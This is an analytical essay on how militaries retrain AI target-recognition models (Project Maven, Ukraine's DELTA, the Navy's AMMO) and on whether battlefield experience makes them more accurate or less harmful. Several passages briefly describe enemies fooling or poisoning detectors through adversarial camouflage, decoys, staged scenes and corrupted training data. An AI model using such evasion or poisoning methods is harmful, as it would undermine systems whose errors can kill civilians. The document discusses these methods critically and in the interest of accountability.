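| Field retraining | The parameters of one unit's copy | Minutes to days | The unit, within limits from above | Yes, if the unit kept the earlier version |
| Online learning | Parameters, during use | Seconds | Nobody approves each change, only the method beforehand | Only if the system regularly saves copies |
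| Federated learning | Shared parameters, from many units' training | Hours to days per round | Whoever runs the coordinating computer | A whole round, yes; one unit's share, only if the coordinator kept every contribution |
| Agents' notes and past cases | The text a language model receives | Seconds | Often nobody | Yes, by deletion, though later notes may repeat the error |
| Staff procedures | What people do | Hours for an order, years for doctrine | The commander | Formally yes, but habits persist |

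These arrangements are typical, but an army could organise any of them differently. The last column covers only the change itself, not its effects. If a faulty version has labelled vehicles for a day, other headquarters must separately correct the labels in their own databases. Reinstalling the old version also cannot undo a strike that has already happened.

### The retraining cycle

Retraining begins with collecting data, which can be slow. A drone in the air may be able to send back a few frames by radio, but radio hardly travels through seawater, so an underwater drone's sonar images mostly stay on board until the drone surfaces or a crew recovers it.

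People then label what they have collected, normally by drawing a box around each object and naming it. To name an object correctly, someone has to know what it is. The patrol knew because it walked up to the excavator, but no one visits most of the vehicles a drone films, so analysts have to judge them from the same images the model was given.

Training repeats one small calculation many times:

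new θ = old θ − η × gradient of L

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are on the training examples. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and η is a small number that limits the size of the step. Each example may therefore influence the model only very slightly, a feature of deep learning that Kott and Stump objected to. The patrol's single photograph will change little by itself. Engineers need many photographs of excavators, from different angles and in different light, before the new version reliably tells excavators from guns.

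The engineers then test the model on labelled images that they kept out of training. This is the weakest step in fast cycles, because fresh test images are scarce. On 500 images, a model that is right 90% of the time will often score a percentage point or more above or below 90% by chance. An apparent gain of two points from one version to the next may therefore also be due to chance.

If the new version passes, engineers convert it to run on the drone's or vehicle's own processor, an authority approves its release (in some cases after a legal review), and units install it. Engineers then have to monitor it. They usually have no correct answers to compare its outputs with in the field, so they watch for indirect signs of trouble, such as falling confidence scores, unfamiliar images or a rise in operators' corrections. Layton expected any learned model to become less accurate as conditions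 changed from those in its training data. He concluded that people must keep checking its outputs and cannot "set and forget" it.

### Why new examples can erase old ones

A neural network uses the same parameters for everything it recognises, so training it on new images can make it worse at recognising what it learned before. For example, a model trained on desert images might label 90% of vehicles there correctly. If the army moves to a snowy country, engineers might train the model further on snow images alone. Each training step then adjusts the parameters to reduce errors on snow, without checking the effect on desert images. The model could reach 90% on snow while falling to 60% on desert, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Engineers who test the new version only on snow will not notice the drop until the army returns to the desert.

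The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones each time the model is retrained. A central team that has stored its whole collection can do this, but a unit at the front often cannot because it has the model without the images it was trained on.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method that does not need the old images during the new training. It adds a penalty for moving parameters that mattered for the earlier task, and they named it elastic weight consolidation. Training then minimises

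L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the loss on the new examples and θᵢ* is the value that parameter i had after the earlier training. Fᵢ is the parameter's importance for the earlier task. Engineers estimate it from the old data, before they put the data away, by measuring how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in that parameter. The number λ sets how heavily the old task counts.

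Suppose two parameters were both at 0 after the desert training, and the new loss for each is (θ − 10)², so that the snow images alone would move both to 10. With λ equal to 2, the total is smallest at θ = 10/(1 + F). A parameter with an importance of 9 moves only to 1, while one with an importance of 0.1 moves to about 9.1. The model therefore learns about snow mainly through parameters that mattered little for the desert images.

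The first parameter now fits the snow images badly. If the two tasks need opposite values of the same important parameter, the penalty can only produce a compromise. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and Atari games. A single network that learned ten games with the penalty did much better than one trained without it, but not as well as ten separate networks.

Continual learning can also train software to repeat its mistakes, if the software treats its own confident guesses as correct labels. If fifty drones each learn from what they film, they end up running fifty different models, and a test of one gives little information about the others. Layton added that battlefield data can quickly lose relevance, and that a force may not have time to retrain its models on what it has just collected.

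### Project Maven's first deployment

Elsewhere in the same paper, however, Layton wrote that deep networks improve because they "continually train themselves on new data received while in operation". As a general description this is wrong. "Deep" refers to the number of layers in a network. Developers decide separately whether its parameters keep changing in use, and they usually freeze them. Layton himself gave a good reason for this when he warned that systems that retrain in use can become steadily more erratic. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to improve by talking to people on Twitter. Users taught it racist abuse, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. He also observed that a model trained on one fixed dataset is more predictable, though less able to cope with change.

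Early work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for recognising objects in drone video, shows how armed forces update such models in practice. According to Allen (2017), people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. Labelling, training and feedback from analysts ran in parallel, so the developers could find out early when an approach was not working. The first models reached analysts in early December 2017, just over six months after the project received funding.

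The first deployment was to US Africa Command. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, told a conference in May 2018 that he thought his team had trained that algorithm "six times in five days", Defense Daily reported. The software had a button marked "train AI", which an analyst could press if the software labelled a palm tree as a person. The button captured the frames just before and after that moment, Floyd told the same audience, according to C4ISRNet. Training came later, after the team had taken the frames out of the theatre and relabelled them. The developer then retrained the model, and the team sent the new version back. Floyd said the whole cycle took about a day, sometimes less, which is consistent with six versions in five days.

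This was central retraining that analysts in the field could trigger, and it was remarkably fast for 2017. How much it helped is unclear, because Floyd gave no error rates for any of the six versions. In his summary, he didn't mention a test between retraining and redeployment, though there may have been one. He did say that a model trained on one region might make "a few silly mistakes" in another, so the first version may just have been a poor fit for Africa. To deal with forgetting, he wanted operators to be able to choose among algorithms tailored to different parts of the world, an approach close to the ten separate networks.

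Analysts could also change what the software showed them without retraining it. Floyd described a sliding scale of confidence. At 80%, the software would point out only objects it rated at least 80% likely, while at 20% it would show many more doubtful objects, including some that a person might miss. A unit that finds the right setting for its mission has learned something useful, but the model itself has not changed.

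### Ukraine's combat data

Ukraine has since built a feedback loop on a much larger scale. Its military uses DELTA, a battle-management system that gathers drone video and other reports into a shared picture. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, a release that Janes dates to 10 August 2026, describes a platform called Avengers Labs with 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield. Most come from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding new ones. A detection system trained on these frames runs inside DELTA and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Footage from the front thus trains the model that helps soldiers find targets, and their next flights supply more footage, so the system very nearly meets the fourth part of the definition.

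The ministry says the system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. A single figure from one date cannot show whether the model improved as the collection grew. In its release, the ministry also gives no timetable for new versions and does not say who approves them. If Russia sends a new type of vehicle to the front, it is unclear whether the model will recognise it within days or only after months.

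Five million frames probably contain far fewer than five million separate observations. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, spoke earlier in 2026 of millions of frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. If both figures describe the same collection, each flight supplied somewhere between 50 and 250 frames on average, and many of those presumably show the same vehicle moments apart.

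Labelling is the slow part. At ten seconds a frame, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to label 5 million frames. Raw video is far easier to get. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. Taking one frame per second from that footage would produce 1.8 billion frames, which would take one person about 2,500 years to label at the same pace. Any developer with that much video has to choose a small part of it to label or let software do most of the labelling.

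Ukraine runs a second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, which it created with Palantir and launched in January 2026 (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access. The platform's data include ordinary and thermal images of aircraft and drones in different weather and at different times of day (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). One of the main uses is to train interceptor drones to recognise the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine.

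Allies have been keen to join. Ukraine announced in April that German partners would get data from DELTA, and in August it signed an agreement with Britain (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Britain was the first foreign country to gain access to Avengers Labs itself. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) described the terms in September. The British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. To protect soldiers who are still fighting, Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays their release. Companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the dataset. In November, Denmark's new military AI centre also signed up (Teige, 2026, *Danish Military Joins Ukraine’s AI Lab*).

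These terms are roughly the reverse of federated learning, because the data stay in one place and developers bring their models there. Ukraine keeps control of data its allies want, but this protection means that foreign developers have to work with slightly outdated information, which matters more for learning enemy tactics than for recognizing tanks.

Some uses are far from the front. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a pilot project that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor. The sensor is meant to protect a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors", and might later guard airports, prisons and railways. A model trained on battlefield data will need new examples and new tests before anyone relies on it to interpret footsteps near a British site.

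Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, predicts a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues. He argued that the side whose system has more data, and interprets them better, will gain the advantage (Hunder, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, 2026). Russia appears to be acting on the same belief. In October the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the country's defence ministry was developing its own platform to give drone developers combat data, and that more than 40 organisations had joined (*Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI*, 2026). Sputnik's is the only account of the platform cited here.

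### The US Navy's mine-hunting models

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. In *Arize Ai — AMMO*, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, says the project's software must monitor the models after deployment, get data off the vehicles, retrain the models, prepare them for the vehicles' hardware, validate them and redeploy them. One contractor's tools group similar images so that developers can spot a new kind of target sooner.

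The project's best-known achievement is speed, but the figures vary with who gives them and what they count.

| What the figure covers | Before | After | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a model, shown at an exercise in autumn 2023 | Six months | A few days | The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit |
| Retraining a model | 12 months | 6 days | Domino, a contractor |
| Deploying it to underwater drones | 6 months | 6 days | Domino |
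| Preparing drones trained on Russian mines to find Iranian ones | A year | A week | Domino's chief operating officer, as a hypothetical case |

Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* gives the official reduction as 97%, and Verdict describes the same change as a drop from six months to a few days. A 97% cut from six months leaves five or six days, which agrees with the deployment time in Domino's *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs*. Neither report gives an official figure to compare with Domino's 12 months for retraining.

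In April 2026, while American forces were clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its work on AMMO. Stone (2026) reported in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* that the software lets the Navy see how its models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. The Navy did not immediately comment. The performance figures all measure how soon a new version reaches the drones. Faster updates give the Navy more chances to fix a model that misses mines, but even if a new version arrives in six days, it can still be worse than the one it replaces.

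### Retraining at the front

The US Army's pipeline, Project Linchpin, follows much the same cycle. The Army collects and checks data from intelligence, cyber and electronic-warfare sensors, trains models in a secure environment, deploys them to cloud systems and battlefield networks, then monitors them and refines them with users' feedback (*The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin*, European Security & Defence, 2025). In October 2025 the general in charge expected the project to be renamed but said the Army would keep the capability. *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that the Army would bring the project under Next Generation Command and Control, its new command network.

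The Army also wants to retrain models much closer to the fighting. Joe Welch, a senior official responsible for the new network, said the aim was for developers and soldiers to be able to "fine-tune models at the edge", meaning on equipment in the field. But the Army's own account, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025), opens with the words "There are no algorithms in foxholes – yet". By then the 4th Infantry Division had trained models to examine sensor data and nominate targets in exercises in Colorado, with a commander deciding whether to fire. A colonel who managed the Army's data and AI programmes explained that AI is harder to use at lower levels because a foxhole has very little storage or computing power, whereas strategic headquarters have nearly unlimited amounts of both. In January 2026 a team in Project ARIA, another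 Army effort, received approval to build ways of delivering models to tactical units, according to *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA* (Song, 2026).

Striveworks, a supplier working on the Army's new network, claims to be further along. It says operators can use its software to detect when a model is losing accuracy and retrain or adapt it "in minutes rather than months", even without a connection. The claim comes from a company press release, though minutes of computing are plausible for a small model and a few hundred images. The unit would still have to label those images correctly and test the result, perhaps with a few dozen pictures and no copy of the original training data to check whether the model had forgotten what it learned earlier.

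Even that would fall short of the real-time learning Kott and Stump required, from very few examples, mostly unlabelled and some of them staged by the enemy. They contrasted ImageNet, a research collection in which each photograph has one main label, with field images in which rubble hides half of the object. They hoped domain adaptation and meta-learning would provide part of the solution. Domain adaptation fits a model to new surroundings, for example by changing only a small part of it. Meta-learning trains a model beforehand to adapt quickly, perhaps in a single step.

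The requirement to learn from few examples has become much easier to meet since 2019. A large model already trained on varied data can often learn a new category from a handful of labelled images, and a language model can use examples in its prompt without retraining. The Ukrainian and American programmes mostly avoid the other requirements. Ukraine makes up for the shortage of labels by producing millions of them, and the Navy shortens the time it takes for data to get from the drone to the developers and for an updated model to get back. Both approaches leave time for a person to look at an image before a model learns from it. That check is also the best chance of noticing that the enemy has staged the image. Kott and Stump thought a network that learned during the fight would need some substitute for that person, and suggested checking each model against other models and other kinds of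 sensor.

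## Whether experience makes the network more accurate

People who expect a network to improve with use seldom write out the argument. It needs four premises:

1. Operations produce more data, and the data cover the places and objects that matter.
2. The data come with reliable labels.
3. Future cases resemble past ones.
4. More accurate models lead to better outcomes.

The conditions under which experience improves accuracy hold better for some tasks than for others. They probably hold quite well for a drone that hunts one type of mine in the same strait for six months, because divers can examine what it finds and the mines do not react to the search. They hold much less well for a network that tries to tell an enemy's lorries from farmers' lorries while the enemy watches which ones get hit.

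### Data come from where the sensors already look

Armies at war collect plenty of data, as Ukraine's 5 million labelled frames show, but armies at peace find this harder. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. Some of the writers worried that China, which has not fought a war in over four decades, lacks combat data for training its weapons. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of real combat, so a model trained on them may behave differently in a war. Experts from a naval academy complained that some military data exist only on paper. The remedies they and others proposed include simulation, methods that learn from few examples, and help from commercial firms.

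Bresnick warns that the writers may not know about secret programmes and that censorship may have affected what they published. But they were mostly writing for other Chinese specialists and had little reason to invent these problems. Their complaint also partly supports the case for learning networks, since they assume combat data would be worth having.

Even a large amount of data can have gaps, because sensors record only what people or software point them at. If two districts have equal enemy activity but staff happen to give the first one 60% of the sensor time, the network makes 60% of its detections there. If software then allocates each week's sensor time in proportion to the previous week's detections, the first district keeps getting 60%, and collecting more data this way never corrects the mistake.

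A rule that favours the busier district more strongly makes matters worse. If software allocates time by the square of the detections, a district that now has a share s gets a new share of

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

The first district's share then rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. By then the network has a lot of evidence that nearly all the enemy's activity is in the first district.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a related result about software that sends police to places where police have already found crime. In their model, an officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day and is more likely to visit the one with more recorded crime. Any crime the officer finds is added to that neighbourhood's count. If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting counts and on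 luck. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

Independent reports, such as calls from residents, weaken this effect but do not remove it. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second neighbourhood has about 52% of the crime. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, it ends up with 54% of the visits if calls carry half the weight in the data, and 62% if they carry a tenth. On a battlefield, patrols and intercepted radio messages could provide such independent reports.

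A simple correction is to divide detections by hours of observation. Sixty detections in 60 hours and 40 in 40 hours are both one an hour, so the false difference disappears. This works only while somebody keeps sending sensors to the quiet district. Military staffs also use far more information than a count of detections, so both allocation rules exaggerate the danger. Still, a commander short of drones will be tempted to send them where they found something last time.

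Corrections have a similar bias. The drone that detected nine vehicles out of ten also raised about a hundred false alarms. An analyst can correct these easily because the software draws a box around each one. The missed vehicle has no box, so an analyst will label it only if they happen to notice it. A model retrained on such corrections should raise fewer false alarms but may learn nothing about the vehicles it misses.

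### Igloo White and the trouble with labels

Battle damage assessment is an unreliable source of labels because a strike often destroys the evidence. Smoke hides the target, the aircraft leaves, and usually nobody can go and look. The crews who report the result may also want credit for it.

The assessment may not show whether the model identified the target correctly. An army might strike 1,000 vehicles that its model identified as guns, when 800 are guns and 200 are excavators. If analysts can see only burnt metal, they may record 1,000 guns destroyed. Retraining on those labels makes the model more likely to classify the next excavator as a gun. If engineers also test the new version on images labelled this way, it can score 100% while identifying only 80% of the vehicles correctly.

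The United States had this problem with Igloo White, the sensor network it used from 1967 to 1973 to watch the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos to the war in the South. Aircraft dropped microphones and seismic sensors along the roads, and other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand. Computers there collated the signals, which analysts used to work out the speed and direction of truck convoys. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). The system had no learned models, but its staff revised the sensor layout from season to season.

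The Air Force reported that it destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks on the trail in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Some of the network's apparent improvement was probably real, since the later gunships carried better night sensors and heavier guns.

The totals are hard to believe, however. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history, gives the initial claim for 1970–71 as 20,926 trucks. The surveillance centre's own analysts estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. To reach the claimed total in a season of about 200 days, American aircraft would have had to hit the equivalent of that whole fleet every 33 days. This was possible in principle, because North Vietnam imported new trucks and aircraft could hit a repaired truck again. But General William Momyer, who had earlier commanded the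 air force responsible for the campaign, later said that claims had at times been double the enemy's stock of trucks.

The Air Force tried to check the claims using video recorded through the night sensors of its gunships, which claimed 12,741 of the trucks, but fires and explosions blinded the cameras. Interpreters could confirm at most half of the reported hits, and a hit did not always destroy the truck. Officers disagreed about the unconfirmed reports. One wing commander insisted that his crews counted a truck only if it exploded or burned. The commander of another special operations unit suspected that the airborne observers were "telling commanders what they want to hear".

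Outsiders discounted the claims by very different amounts. Staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that most officials took off about 30%, while the Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that took off 75%. A claim of 20,000 trucks would therefore fall to either 14,000 or 5,000. A model trained on the original claims would have learned from between 6,000 and 15,000 false successes, and nobody could have identified them.

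The Air Force historian Eduard Mark, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, defended the claims as a reasonable starting point because North Vietnam had imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. This match is weak evidence because, as Nalty points out, North Vietnam may have ordered many of the trucks for its planned 1972 invasion.

Estimates of what the bombing achieved varied even more than the truck counts. Nalty reports several, although they cover different periods and do not all measure quite the same thing.

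| Who made the estimate | Period | Share of supplies that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Air Force, just after the campaign | 1970–71 | 11.7% |
| General Momyer, a few years later | 1970–71 | About 25% |
| Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon | The campaign as a whole | More than two thirds |
| General George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief | 1968–69 | At least 85% to 90% |

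The sensors often worked. A general who visited the centre in the 1970–71 season judged that it was locating and tracking vehicles in less than five minutes. But it could do so only on roads that the Americans had found. Planners tried to allow for this in 1970 by placing bands of sensors across natural bottlenecks, including valleys where the enemy might build a new road. But in March 1972, North Vietnam invaded with tanks and artillery that the network had largely missed. Five years of data could not reveal the other roads because the system had covered only the known ones, as an Air Force analyst, C. V. Sturdevant, explained to his commander.

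Today's labels are often much better. An analyst can learn far more from a clear drone video of a vehicle in daylight than from a flash in the jungle at night, and can name the vehicle without knowing what happened to it later. Ukraine's collection mainly needs labels of this kind. But some of the Chinese writers Bresnick studied doubted that anyone could credibly label data from a complex battle in which the enemy used deception. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, noted that a bad decision sometimes succeeds by luck, and a machine that learns from results may then copy it.

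Labels for people are less reliable than labels for vehicles. US Africa Command maintained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians. Amnesty International alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians. A military document obtained by The Intercept (2019) showed that the command had tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible. The document also suggested that the command might be classing all men of military age killed in strikes as combatants. If so, the command would record a strike on the wrong men as a success.

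Corrections may also come too late to be useful. In August 2026, Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* reported that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility for those deaths, which occurred in Yemen in 2025. A model retrained every week on the military's own assessments could have gone through dozens of versions by then.

### An enemy who changes

Even perfectly labelled training data records past conditions, so a model can become less accurate when conditions change. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Snow, a new camera or a different country can cause one. Project Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book, cited in Bot Mutiny's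 *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept. Those results were poor even by the standards of the time, and they are weak evidence about current models.

Detectors can still lose accuracy when new images differ from those used in training. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, covering seven of the types. Accuracy fell substantially, although most of the vehicles were plainly visible in close-up. The detector had trouble distinguishing the types once leaves or nets hid the details it had relied on.

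The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that the right new examples help. Stein and colleagues used image-generating models to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs, retrained the detector and tested it again on photographs of real camouflage. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds and names objects correctly with few false alarms. The score rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from infrared and other sensors as well as the eye, it rose by only 4.4 points, and only after they fine-tuned the image generator on a few real examples.

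These are large gains from a controlled test, and developers could have made the ones for foliage and netting before the enemy used either. But the gains depended on knowing what to prepare for. They were smallest for the camouflage that the image generators had learned least about, and the generators would have learned even less about an entirely new method. The test also used ground-level photographs, which are easier to analyze than drone footage of a distant vehicle.

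An enemy that adapts can make a network less accurate even when every update works. Suppose a model recognises 90% of uncovered vehicles and 40% of camouflaged ones. While the enemy camouflages a fifth of its vehicles, the model recognises 80% overall. The enemy notices its losses and starts to camouflage four fifths, which lowers the overall figure to 50%. Engineers then retrain the model until it recognises 60% of camouflaged vehicles. This raises the overall figure to 66%, which is still below the original 80%.

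An enemy can also design its deception to fool the software. *VFACamou* (2026) describes camouflage that looks natural to people but markedly reduces the detection rates of several common models. Decoys cause the opposite error, making the network detect vehicles that are not there. Nalty writes that North Vietnamese troops may have fooled Igloo White's microphones with recordings of truck noise, and that they drove animals up the trail to set off other sensors. An enemy can also stage scenes for the network to learn from, or break into the computers that store the training images and poison the data. The Chinese writers in Bresnick's study worried about both decoys and poisoned data, and some added that a larger dataset is harder to protect.

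*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge tools for spotting unfamiliar images on speed as well as accuracy, because a warning that arrives after the mission is of little use. It also notes that even models built for aerial imagery handle some kinds of shift better than others.

Unfamiliar images do not always cause mistakes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested classifiers trained on simulated radar images of vehicles. For two of the classifiers, between 18% and 30% of the real radar images counted as outliers, depending on the test's settings. On average, the classifiers still identified the real images very well. Engineers can use outlier detection to decide where to look for problems, but they still need correct labels to find out whether the model is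 failing.

### Somalia and the question of outcomes

A more accurate model can also lead to worse outcomes if people act on it more often. An army that carries out 100 strikes and picks the wrong target in 10% of them makes 10 mistakes. If better software halves the error rate and the army carries out 300 strikes, it makes 15 mistakes.

A correct detection may also leave out information the commander needs. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The detection was correct, but it could not show who was inside. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, identifies the men as farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed two of them and blew off the right arm of the third.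 The US military rejected the survivor's claim, and the results of a second review remain unpublished.

Shabibi's article, written with the monitoring group Airwars, also contains one of the few attempts to compare civilian harm before and after a military adopted such a system. Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny relays the article's figures for alleged American strikes in the country:

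| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row is calculated by division. Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher rate may also be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, so the difference could easily arise without any change in the underlying risk.

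The larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This reportedly removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that Africa Command could now kill anyone it judged a member of the armed group al-Shabaab. During most of the Obama years, a suspected member also had to pose a threat to the United States. The directive also reduced the coordination required between military and intelligence agencies before a strike. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role.

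Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The looser rules also complicate the comparison because they already applied in about nine of the 24 months before Maven. Comparing only those nine months with the later period would be fairer but would leave even fewer strikes to count.

The records have weaknesses. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information for the years before 2019. A different organisation therefore took over the collection during the second period, which may have affected what was recorded. Airwars also finds it increasingly hard to tell which country carried out a strike.

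Above all, nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. If it contributed to only 10 of the 153 strikes, it can hardly explain the totals. Shabibi concedes that the secrecy makes it nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. The article finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, although its title implies that Maven was to blame. The finding is a reasonable reading of the figures, but they are equally compatible with Maven having prevented some deaths in a campaign that was becoming more dangerous for other reasons.

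Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the reply, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, includes no figures. The company may be right that a better picture sometimes reveals a family in a house or a bus near a target in time for a commander to call off the strike. A cancelled strike leaves no casualties for Airwars to count, so this benefit would be very hard for outsiders to see.

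### What measurement would settle it

Engineers can test fairly easily whether the models improve by running an old version alongside the new one on recordings made after both had finished training. They would choose the recordings at random, including some from places the network rarely monitors and some in which neither version found anything. People who had not seen either model's output would then label the recordings, using independent evidence such as patrol reports wherever possible.

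In the camouflage example, the old version would score 50% on the new recordings and the new version 66%, so retraining was worthwhile. But the old version had earlier scored 80%, so the network as a whole had still become less accurate. If a programme publishes only the 66%, readers cannot tell whether retraining helped or whether the network is more accurate than it used to be. Ukraine's 70% figure has the same limitation.

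Outcomes are much harder to test. The military would have to record which software and version contributed to each strike. It would then have to compare similar units operating under the same rules, ideally with some chosen at random to get the new version first. An independent body would have to investigate the results. If the true rates of civilian harm were 1 in 7 strikes in one group and 1 in 5 in the other, a study would need nearly 700 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

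Somalia cannot supply that many quickly. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the United States had carried out at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the start of December, a record for the country. In 2025, Africa Command also stopped publishing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. The 13,000 targets American forces struck in the war with Iran would be more than enough if the Pentagon recorded what Maven contributed to each strike and let outsiders investigate a random sample.

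## What the shared picture and machine recommendations do to command

Commanders already act on what these networks show them, whether or not the models are getting more accurate. This changes how they command even when every label is correct.

Suppose a brigade commander orders a battalion to keep enemy artillery from hitting a bridge until the engineers have crossed. Authority is the right to give that order. Intent is its purpose, here a usable bridge. Planning means working out which guns to look for and what to attack them with. Supervision means watching the operation and stepping in if it goes wrong.

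A learning network probably changes supervision most, because a distant headquarters can now watch what only a captain used to see. Planning changes almost as much once software starts proposing plans. Formal authority does not change. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force's trials of such software, pointed out in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that a battle manager cannot order a cyberattack, however good the software's proposal. Intent still has to come from a person, but the commander must now express part of it as numbers that software can use. Retraining the model can change the effect of those numbers without anyone giving a new order.

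### Two predictions about the shared picture

Mission command rests on the view that no headquarters can know enough, or decide quickly enough, to make every important decision in a battle. Optimists, including proponents of network-centric warfare, predict that a shared picture will make it easier to let subordinates decide. A captain who can see that the company on the left has halted can slow down without asking anyone.

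In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) defend a version of this. They cite research in which extra information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They therefore want detailed data to flow up from the field, while software sends each unit only what it needs for its mission. In their opening vignette, a Ukrainian captain receives a single alert about an armoured column and requests a strike, which follows moments later. Matei and Reed do not say who approved the strike, and without knowing that, we can't tell whether the captain was exercising mission command.

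A better example comes from Afghanistan in late 2001, where small American special forces teams shared a network and a web page with no single tactical commander. A pilot noticed flashing lights in the mountains and reported them to the soldier who ran the page. A nearby team read the message, identified a Taliban convoy and called in a Navy aircraft, which bombed it within minutes. *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (MIT Technology Review, 2004) attributes the story to John Arquilla, an academic who favoured this way of fighting. The story is a single anecdote about elite soldiers whose enemy could not jam their radios.

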